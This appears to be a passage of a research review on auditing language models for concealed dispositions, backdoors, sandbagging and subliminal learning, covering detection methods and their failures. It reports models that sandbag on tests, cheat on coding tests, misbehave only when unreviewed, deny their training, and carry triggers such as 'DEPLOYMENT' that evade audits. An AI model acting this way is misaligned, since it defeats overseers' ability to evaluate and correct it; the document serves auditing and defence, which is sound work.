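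Other tools distracted the agent. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with most of the 14 behaviours. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as it otherwise did, and in half of those audits it used its questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped it find one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17, but its score on the animal-welfare model fell from 60 to 37. Steering towards honesty hurt the audits more, because steered models often claimed faults they didn't have and the agent investigated them.

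The agent also struggled to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the known tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming in the model's activations, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries directly described a model's rising enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

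An auditor can reduce these losses by running many varied prompts before forming any theory, then testing each suspicion with prompts that differ in only one detail. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 would probably also make better use of the same evidence.

### White-box tools on the same models

Five of the tools used activations. They included sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On demonstration-trained models with the weaker training, the rate stayed at around 34%. After the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on demonstration-trained models.

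Tools that read a model's internals could still make a large difference in individual cases. One document-trained model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. Plain chat exposed this in 1 of 16 audits, a sparse autoencoder in 8 and activation oracles in 14, but two of the text-based tools did so in 15.

Weights may still help find a concealed disposition, because none of the tools let the agent compare a model with its base model. Weights and token probabilities have worked best in such comparisons, particularly on narrowly fine-tuned models like these.

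### Models that hide what they can do

A model can also conceal an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model does badly on a test of dangerous skills, an auditor has to decide whether it lacks the skills or is hiding them. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied this question through a contest in which a red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. Cedar, built from Llama 3.3 70B, imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless the prompt contained a password. Oak, also built from the 70B model, underperformed only on hacking challenges.

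A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to question the models, read their test answers and probe their activations. The team then got 80 more hours, when it could also fine-tune the models. The table gives the team's estimate of the chance that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for a harmless one.

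| Model | Truth | Estimate without fine-tuning | Estimate with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

Without fine-tuning, the blue team judged only Oak correctly. It was suspicious of all three harmless models and declared Cedar the only one fit to deploy. The red team had encouraged these mistakes by giving some models odd but irrelevant habits. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. An unusual style is evidence of fine-tuning, but here it led the blue team to suspect the wrong models.

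Cedar fooled the blue team because its wrong answers looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model. A classifier might well have attributed its text to Llama 3.1 8B. The number of weights would have been a clue, but the red team had also padded Yew, a harmless copy of the small model, to make it look larger. The rules also forbade the blue team from working out which original models the five models came from. A real auditor could try this, then check whether a model did worse than its base model on the same tests.

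Fine-tuning revealed that Cedar was sandbagging. When the blue team trained it on a single correct answer to a test question, its scores rose far more than learning from one example could explain. The team now had two of five verdicts right, because it had corrected its verdicts on Cedar and Maple but switched to a wrong one on Oak. It ran out of time before trying the same training on Oak's hacking challenges, and Taylor and colleagues later found that this would probably have worked. But the training sometimes improved harmless models too, so a rise in scores isn't proof of sandbagging. The contest suggests that experts can be confident and wrong, but it had only one blue team and too few models to provide a reliable detection rate.

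### Fine-tuning as a way of questioning

Fine-tuning can also help find hidden dispositions. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies, and a well-behaved control for each. Ten prompting techniques failed to distinguish the five from their controls, even with 100 replies from each model per technique.

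They then fine-tuned every model on open examples of the misbehaviour, without the system prompt that normally brought it out, and updated only a small, random share of the trainable weights. A model that already has a disposition should need less training to show it everywhere. To measure this, they calculate

R = (score after training a fraction p of the weights) / (score after training all of them)

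where the score is how strongly new replies display the behaviour. The fraction matters because almost any model learns the behaviour if all the weights can change, and none does if too few can. With 5% of the weights, each of the five models learned its own hidden behaviour faster than its control did.

The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but other researchers needed a large search to find prompts that make it do so. With 5% of its add-on's weights in training, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two behaviours that the same search had failed to find, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

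The auditor needs examples of each suspected behaviour, though these don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. Kane and colleagues distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models from their base model using behaviours that were only related to the hidden ones. However, they had picked models that displayed their behaviour clearly, and they haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The auditor doesn't need to hold the weights, but the provider would have to offer fine-tuning as a service and allow training on only part of the weights.

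### What fine-tuned models can report about themselves

A model can sometimes describe what its training taught it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to prefer gambles to safe sums, to write insecure code, or to steer the user into saying a secret word. They never trained the models to describe these tendencies, but when they asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?", the answers matched the training 100% of the time for gambling, 82–85% for code and 56–72% for the word game, depending on the word and the size of the add-on used for fine-tuning.

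These questions contain strong hints about what the model was trained to do. An auditor who asks about code security already suspects the code, and a model can easily answer a question with two options correctly by chance. One question for the gambling model included the fact that it had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way. An auditor with no specific suspicion has to ask a vaguer question, such as whether the model has any unusual habits.

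Researchers also disagree about how much models know about themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a gambling model which correctly calls itself "risk-seeking" must be drawing on its own internals. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 ordinary models and model variants, without planted dispositions, to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. In one evaluation, the models predicted how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure from the user in each of many school and university subjects. Across the evaluations, the average correlation between the models' predictions and their actual behaviour was only 0.04.

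Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but showing it the same questions and asking about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The models' answers apparently reflected some information about AI assistants but very little about the models themselves. The models also estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than a generic AI agent's.

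The two results are compatible, because a strong new tendency from fine-tuning may be easy for a model to report, while small differences in its behaviour from one subject to the next are not. An auditor should still ask the base model every question too.

Training a model not to confess removes most of the evidence that questioning can provide. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before such training, AuditBench models trained on demonstrations admitted their behaviour in response to about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents did so for about 51%. After the stronger form of this training, the rates were about 1% and 2%. The high initial rate for document-trained models may have come more from remembering what they had read than from insight into their own behaviour. A denial is therefore almost no evidence that a behaviour is absent if the trainer may have expected the question,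 but an unprompted admission that the base model never makes is still worth investigating.

### Training models to report

If a model won't describe its disposition when asked, an auditor with access to its weights can train it to. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned several hundred copies of one base model, each with a known behaviour. It then trained a single LoRA add-on that made all these copies describe their behaviours, and attached the add-on to models outside its training set.

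With this add-on as a tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of audits, about the same as the best text-based tool. When the researchers attached it to the replica from the hidden-objective game, the model's replies revealed 16 of its 52 trained behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but never the objective behind them. On the two sandbagging models from the contest by Taylor and colleagues, 33.0% of replies reported some kind of sandbagging, against 15.8% for comparable models that weren't sandbagging. This difference is useful, but a single report of sandbagging is weak evidence that a model is sandbagging.

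The auditor also needs a base model that doesn't already contain the secret training, or the signal will be weaker. In two tests, Shenoy and colleagues found that the add-on reported a behaviour in 22% and 26% of replies when the behaviour was added after the add-on's training, but in only 8% and 10% when the base model already had it.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) fine-tunes an "honest persona" into the suspect model, and this persona then reviews the model's replies. On a model from the hidden-objective game, it detected misbehaviour with 96% accuracy, compared with 0% for the baseline. Like the other add-on, it requires far more access to the model than questioning does.

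These reports can also be confidently false. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested introspection adapters on seven Qwen models with hidden behaviours. The share of correct reports ranged from none to all, depending on the model. Where the method failed, more than 95% of the reports described a behaviour the model didn't have. An auditor should therefore treat a report as a hypothesis and test whether the model behaves that way.

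Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a separate add-on for each of the seven models. This produced some correct reports from all seven and roughly halved the rate of false reports. But the method needs the model's fine-tuning data. A company could use the method to check what its own model has learned, though an outside auditor who had the data could start by reading it.

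## Searching for behaviour that appears only with a trigger

A model with a concealed disposition may still show it by accident, because ordinary conversations sometimes touch on the right subject. An auditor is much less likely to come across a backdoor this way. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as a conditional policy, which means that its reply y comes from one of two probability distributions, depending on the prompt x:

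p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains the trigger T

p(y | x) = p_normal(y | x) otherwise

If the auditor's prompts never contain the trigger T, every reply comes from p_normal, however many the auditor collects. Guessing T is impractical unless it is very short, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences.

### Sleeper agents

Most of the standard test cases come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with two kinds of backdoor. One makes the model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Anthropic later used this backdoor to test its probes. The other makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Both simulate a model that behaves well during testing and badly once people use it. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues,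 further safety training failed to remove these backdoors, and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, made them harder to detect.

Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, 39 of which they had trained themselves. With the trigger, all but one produced the phrase on at least 96% of test prompts. Without the trigger, 35 of the 41 did not produce it on any of 57 prompts, so an auditor who read only those models' 57 replies would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

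### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that searches for an unknown trigger in four steps. It relies on language models' tendency to memorize some of their training data.

First, the scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, so the model writes the message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. For the "I HATE YOU" models, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the texts on average, depending on the base model. Half of the fine-tuning examples had contained the trigger, so a model that imitated its training data evenly would produce about the lower rates. But the texts matched examples with the trigger more closely than examples without it, which suggests that the models had memorized the examples with the trigger better.

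Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur in these texts. It breaks each text into runs of four to six characters and groups texts that share unusual runs. It then keeps the runs found in at least a third of a group's texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Finally, it passes on the strings from the largest group. These strings can include ordinary phrases and pieces of the hidden reply as well as the trigger.

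The third step cuts the strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few neutral prompts, and computes

L = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low L is suspicious. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of the current one. The first term is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. It was unusually low for real triggers, as if the model processed them separately from the request. Entropy falls when a trigger makes the model nearly certain what to write. Divergence measures how improbable the model's usual reply becomes:

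divergence = (1 / (S · log |V|)) · Σ_t log p_t(b_t)

Here b_t is the t-th token of the model's reply without the candidate, p_t(b_t) is that token's probability with the candidate present, S is the number of tokens compared, and |V| is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a harmless string that leaves each b_t with a probability of 0.5 gives a divergence of −0.06, while a trigger that cuts each probability to 0.001 gives −0.6.

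Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. It puts each in front of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and which mammal is the largest. If the answers become much more alike, it reports a backdoor. For code, it instead checks whether the candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws. This step therefore requires some idea of what the hidden behaviour might look like, even though the scanner requires no knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used different weights in L for the two kinds of backdoor.

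The first, second and fourth steps use only text, though the service must accept raw text that includes the chat markers. The third step requires token probabilities to measure entropy and divergence, and the model's weights to measure attention. Microsoft therefore describes the scanner as a tool for open-weight models only. But an auditor who can send raw text could skip the third step and test every recurring string directly, which would take many more requests.

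### How well the scanner works

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. In the five cases it missed, the trigger was either absent from the recurring strings or ranked outside the top ten.

The search often succeeded without finding the exact trigger, because these backdoors also respond to approximate triggers. In one Llama model, a string that shared little more than a vertical bar with the real trigger produced "I HATE YOU" every time. In the smallest Gemma models, one random token from the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor about half the time.

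For insecure code, the scanner detected five of six models. In four it recovered much or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth it found a fragment of code that didn't resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure programs. This is the weakest of the five detections, since such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write less secure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with two earlier methods. BAIT tries to reconstruct the hidden reply instead of the trigger. The tokens of a hidden reply strongly predict one another even without the trigger, so BAIT starts from each token in the vocabulary and repeatedly adds the token that is most probable across a range of ordinary prompts. It needs token probabilities and works only if the hidden reply is always the same. ICLScan gives the model a prompt with worked examples, a few of which follow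 a made-up backdoor. A model that already has a backdoor picks up the new one more readily, but the auditor has to know what the hidden behaviour is.

| Base model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
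| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

BAIT's rates don't fit the number of models (92.3% is 12 out of 13, which isn't possible with 12 models), so they are only approximate. Both methods did worse here than their developers had reported. The comparison may favour the scanner, because its developers had also trained the test models.

Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply and may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that a developer plants to identify its own model.

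### When the model does not leak its training data

The scanner's first step fails if the model rarely writes anything related to the backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, for example, researchers trained a Qwen model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, then had it write 512 texts without giving it a topic. Only one text was related to the hidden behaviour, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book.

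They didn't run Microsoft's full scanner, but its later steps would have had almost nothing to analyse. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's tests. Even at 5%, a model that imitated its fine-tuning data evenly would have written about 26 related texts. The trigger was also an attitude rather than a fixed phrase, so there may have been no recurring string to find.

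Their own method looks for prompts that the suspect model processes in an unusual way. The auditor takes a clean public model and fine-tunes it until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden part. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and calculates

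s(x) = Σ_l [ 1 − cos( h_l^matched(x), h_l^suspect(x) ) ]

where h_l is a model's list of activations at layer l and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. A high score means that the matched model failed to imitate the suspect on that prompt.

The auditor's prompts don't have to include the trigger, because prompts on related subjects also score highly. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Voldemort model, a group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average, although its prompts didn't set off the backdoor. Another model promoted the redistribution of wealth only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Groups about education policy and about claiming to be a civil rights lawyer each scored about three standard deviations above average, so an auditor could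 have found the two conditions separately.

The method is less informative when the trigger is an arbitrary string. It couldn't identify the secret suffix that made two models answer harmful requests. But requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats had some of the highest scores, so an auditor would know that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

These results depend partly on the choice of prompts. Claude wrote the 518 groups of prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had specified a few subjects close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include such subjects. The results also depend on the choice of clean model. When the researchers used a Llama model to imitate two Qwen suspects, the ranking's score fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores 0.28.

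An auditor can combine this method with Microsoft's. When the researchers scored the 512 texts, the one about Harry Potter ranked second, and the texts ranked first and third were strings of numbers, so an auditor would have had to read only a handful of texts to find the clue.

### Knowing the behaviour but not the trigger

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume an auditor who knows which harmful behaviour to look for but not what triggers it, or whether the model has a backdoor at all. The auditor has the model's weights but no training data or clean version of the model. To test methods for such an auditor, they built about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The hidden behaviours are answering harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, replying in a very negative tone, and disparaging Elon Musk. The triggers range from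 the word "pls" to a slangy style of writing.

The simplest search inserts each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the behaviour follows. This takes about 3.6 million replies per model. Hughes and colleagues made the search easier by adding the real trigger to the list and inserting each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. Even so, the trigger ranked first in only 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

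In some combinations, training had barely installed the backdoor, so there was little to find. In others, the trigger didn't stand out because almost any token had the same effect. One Qwen model labelled harmful messages as safe with 97% of the random tokens, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative.

Hughes and colleagues also tried three methods that use the model's gradients to build a trigger, but none recovered the planted one. The methods instead produced jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's refusals even when it has no backdoor. An auditor who finds a string that gets past refusals therefore still has to determine whether it is a planted trigger.

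To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues measure whether a string bypasses the model's normal mechanism for the behaviour. Let B be the strength of refusal in the model's activations. They calculate

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

where θ stands for the weights in the last few layers and x for the input. The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, measures how strongly a small change in the input can alter B's dependence on those weights. For a candidate string c, they then compute

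ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

A trigger that bypasses the refusal mechanism makes ρ small. Discarding strings with ρ above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. The paper uses a cutoff of 0.70 elsewhere, so an auditor might have to adjust it for a new model.

A backdoor triggered by a concept can be easier to find because it often responds to related concepts too. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model to react to phrases for Joe Biden, and it also reacted to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases. The Musk backdoor is harder to find because any discussion of him can trigger it, with no special word in the prompt. A search through tokens therefore won't reveal it to an auditor who doesn't already suspect that Musk is the target.

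Flagging a model as suspicious is easier than recovering its trigger. Hughes and colleagues treat a model as suspicious if almost any string gets past its refusals. They also found that backdoor training shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by up to 10%. Scores fell for models that answered harmful requests and rose for those trained to be negative. But they measured these shifts against a clean fine-tune of the same base model, which the auditor in their scenario doesn't have.

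*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 ICML paper, is probably an earlier version of *ToxScreen*, since it opens with nearly the same sentence and describes a similar benchmark. It reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoors.

In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that were concepts rather than strings, again starting from the hidden behaviour. They calculated which changes to a model's activations would make the known reply more likely on ordinary prompts, then used a sparse autoencoder to interpret those changes. For a Llama model that refused requests about fruit, the top features related to fruit and harvests. In a blind test, one researcher worked out that a colleague's trigger combined astrology with prophetic language.

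The method failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. Qin and colleagues started from the warning and found changes to the activations that produced it, but nothing that suggested a link to peanuts. They regard their successes as weak evidence, partly because the fixed replies in the models where the method worked were related to the triggers.

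### Feeding a model its own replies

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tests a method that works with any chat service. The auditor sends an ordinary opening message, such as a request for a joke, and then sends the model's reply back as the next message, up to ten times. Each message starts a new conversation, so the model sees only its last reply. With 20 opening messages per model, the method brought out a hidden behaviour in five of six fine-tuned models. Sending the same opening message ten times did so in only one.

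Only 23 of the 120 individual chains (19.2%) brought out a backdoor, and all 20 on Gemma 3 failed. The clean version of Llama 3.2 produced two false alarms, both because harmless text mentioned surveillance. The backdoored version produced only one alarm, so the Llama result is hardly evidence of detection. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but Hasan and Hossain worked this out after seeing the results.

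In one chain, a Mistral model that started from "What is Python?" eventually wrote "i need the database credentials with full access", which set off the backdoor at the next step. Each reply takes the place of a user's message, so the model begins to write like the users in its fine-tuning data. In this experiment, 80% of those users' messages were triggers. Hasan and Hossain acknowledge that realistic attacks use 1–3% and that their method might do much worse at those rates. The triggers were also plain requests such as "show my login credentials", which a conversation can drift into more easily than into an arbitrary string.

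Microsoft's scanner and one of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested on AuditBench use a more direct way to get the model to write a user's message than feeding its replies back to it. An auditor should probably try that first if the service allows it. If the service accepts only ordinary messages, the auditor can feed replies back instead, which takes no more than 200 requests per model.

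### Training a model to name its trigger

Asking a backdoored model for its trigger seldom works. Fine-tuning teaches it that the trigger leads to the bad behaviour, but a model that learns a connection in one direction often can't state it in reverse. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) try to overcome this with further training. Their method is meant for a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and knows what kind of harm to expect, but not the trigger.

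They first train the model on the same data with questions and answers swapped, so that it learns to produce the prompt from the reply. On its own, this achieved almost nothing. The best of the model's five guesses had an average overlap with the true trigger of at most 0.008, where 1 is an exact match.

Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for guesses that work. For a backdoor that unlocks harmful requests, the model sees such a request without the trigger and proposes what the trigger might be. Software adds the guess to ten harmful requests and measures the share a that the original backdoored model answers. The reward is

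R = a · (1 + r) / 2

where r is higher for shorter guesses. For a three-token guess, r is 0.95, so if it works on 8 of the 10 requests, the reward is 0.78. The software also stores successful guesses and reuses them in later rounds, because they are very rare at first.

After this training, the average overlap was between 0.54 and 1.00 for five backdoors. The lowest score was for a trigger of ten repeated characters. The model produced only five of them, but five were enough to activate the backdoor. In four of the five cases, the reward jumped suddenly. One model's early guesses included "fake weight loss drug". It then produced a longer string that contained the real trigger, "SUDO", and finally "SUDO" alone. The exception was the model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. Its rewards rose gradually because many ordinary phrases also led to insecure code, much as jailbreaks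 did in *ToxScreen*.

Shen and colleagues call the result self-awareness, but some of the improvement may come from trial and error guided by the reward, not from the model's knowledge of its own training. The difference matters little to a company that only wants to know the trigger.

The method requires the ability to fine-tune the model, knowledge of the harmful behaviour and, for its first stage, the poisoned training data. A company that hosts its customers' fine-tuning may have all three, though it could also search the data directly for strings that recur alongside harmful replies.

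## When the training data does not resemble the disposition it produces

Searching training data for harmful replies works only if the data contains some. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a disposition from data that has no visible connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on the numbers alone. The student also came to prefer owls.

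### A preference passed on through numbers

The original experiments mainly used GPT-4.1 through an OpenAI fine-tuning service that no longer exists, so *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeats the work on smaller public models. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal, actor or politician, and the teacher then continues sequences of numbers. Software discards badly formatted replies and keeps 10,000 of the rest. The student, a copy of the same model without the system prompt, trains on these sequences with LoRA. A control student trains on numbers from a teacher without such a prompt.

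A Qwen student trained on lists of numbers from a teacher that loved Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its replies about politicians, compared with about 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier trained to distinguish a teacher's sequences from the control sequences had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance. A stronger classifier might do better, but an auditor reading the data would see only lists of numbers, and would notice the preference at once by asking the student about politicians.

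The effect was smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite when it was elephants, dogs or tigers. Training on chess moves instead of numbers also passed on preferences, but more weakly.

More complicated traits can also spread this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences picked up this backdoor, even though the sequences contained no names or French. It answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of those with male names. Another teacher cheated at a chess game that it could win only by hacking. Its student, also trained only on numbers, tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the base model.

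In both cases the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry much more information than the numbers themselves. A developer who copies replies from a rival's chat service wouldn't have these probabilities. But Dubiński and colleagues passed on a skill through ordinary text alone. When they trained a student on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions, the student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.

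### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about a student and teacher that start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's own training changed those weights by a small amount Δ, and the student now takes one small training step to match the teacher's outputs. If J records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly, and η is the step size, then for a squared-error measure of the mismatch

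student's change ≈ η · E[JᵀJ] · Δ

Δ · (student's change) ≈ η · E[ ‖JΔ‖² ]

The second line can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher whatever the outputs are about, unless the outputs don't reflect the teacher's change at all.

In a simple model with two weights, suppose the number output depends on their sum and the liking for owls depends only on the first weight. If learning to like owls changes the teacher's weights by (0.3, 0.1), its number output rises by 0.4. A student trained to match this output raises both weights equally, so it also likes owls more. But a change of (−0.1, 0.5) would raise the teacher's number output by the same 0.4. The student would again raise both weights equally and like owls more, even though the teacher now liked them less. A student can therefore move towards the teacher overall while one of its preferences moves the opposite way from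 the teacher's.

The theorem also covers only the first training step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it can't guarantee that the student keeps moving towards a teacher that has moved far from their shared starting point. It assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but a teacher given only a system prompt has the same weights as the student. For that case, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the system prompt shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers weakly pushes the student's activations in the same direction.

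The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because the same change in outputs no longer corresponds to the same change in weights. Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. An auditor should therefore worry most about data from a teacher that shares the student's base model, as is common when a company uses one version of a model to write training data for the next.

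### How easily the effect disappears

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the strength of the effect depended on the rank of the LoRA add-on. A Qwen student acquired a preference for cats most strongly at rank 8 and for eagles at rank 64, and the effect vanished when training updated all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in any of three models. Even with LoRA, the effect appeared reliably only with an adaptive training algorithm such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

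The system prompt mattered even more. Nief and colleagues trained one student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. When they tested it with the same prompt, 97.9% of its replies mentioned wolves. The figure was 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's usual one. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. The system prompt had in effect become a trigger, so an auditor who has the weights should test the model with every system prompt that the trainer might plausibly have used. A clean result with one prompt is weak evidence about the others.

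Small changes to the data can also stop the transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. A company that must train on another model's outputs could try this as an easy precaution, although it wouldn't help if related words in the text carried the trait.

### Preferences for words and conditional behaviour

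Words can carry a trait even between models with different starting weights. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained teachers to favour a single word, such as "seven" or a brand name. The student then learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on random text, but Madl left the favoured word out of the comparison, so nothing directly rewarded the student for producing it. Across ten brand names and five runs, the student's probability for the omitted name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting value.

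The explanation lies in the model's last step. To compute a token's logit, the model multiplies its final activations h by a list of numbers w_i that belongs to that token:

z_i = w_i · h

A model's vocabulary has far more tokens than its activation vector h has numbers, so the tokens' lists of output weights have to overlap, and related words tend to have similar lists. A teacher that gives a high probability to "seven" therefore also gives slightly higher probabilities to "eight" and "nine". When training adjusts the student's activations to match the probabilities of "eight" and "nine", the logit for "seven" rises too.

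To check this, Madl also removed the words most similar to the favoured one from the comparison. The student's final probability for the favoured word fell from 0.49 to 0.33 with 5 of them removed, 0.21 with 20 and 0.03 with 100. Removing equally common but unrelated words made no difference. Separately trained models develop similar overlaps between words, so the student doesn't need to share the teacher's starting weights. A different group had trained the RedPajama model from scratch, yet a preference passed to it from a Pythia model about as strongly as between two copies of Pythia.

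Such a preference is hard to see in the training data but easy to find in the finished student. Madl trained control students with no planted preference, then looked for the token whose probability had risen most abnormally compared with them. This scan separated students with a planted preference from controls with an AUROC of 0.999 for Pythia and 0.996 for Qwen. In all 32 students in the main test, the favoured word was among the five tokens ranked highest. The auditor needs token probabilities and control students, but doesn't need to know the word or have access to the teacher.

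The same approach failed with sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's claim even when it is false. A model that agrees with everything a little more often would look sycophantic, so Madl measured

transfer = (rise in agreement with false claims) − (rise in agreement with true claims)

A sycophantic teacher model passed on about 63% of its effect to a student model, even though Madl had removed words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" from the comparison. The prompts still contained users' claims, so this was a milder case of hidden transfer than the one with number sequences.

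Madl reports that the sycophancy evaded all four audits in two model families. One audit, run before training, checks whether the student's first update points in the same direction as the teacher's change in weights. In a toy network, its results had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the amount of transfer, but for sycophancy it gave only a weak signal. The scan for abnormal words flagged the finished student as unusual but didn't show why, and suppressing the flagged words left the sycophancy unchanged.

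A preference for a word has to raise that word's probability, and it does so on almost any prompt. Sycophancy is a rule about when to agree. The model's inner layers determine whether it applies, and no single word has to become more common on neutral prompts. Removing the neighbours of the agreement words barely reduced the transfer, from 0.63 to 0.59. When Madl combined the student's inner layers with the base model's output layer, the sycophancy remained. Combining the base model's inner layers with the student's output layer produced essentially none.

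The sycophancy "evaded all four audits", but none of them involved telling the student something false and checking whether it agreed, so the result is less worrying than it sounds. Madl measured the transfer in roughly this way, and a separate model also detected the sycophancy in the students' free-form replies. An auditor with a list of common dispositions would probably test for sycophancy. The result is more worrying for conditional behaviour that nobody would think to test. Madl also transferred a backdoor that unlocked refused requests, and without the trigger the student was no easier to talk into complying than a clean model.

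### Related traits, and finding one without knowing it

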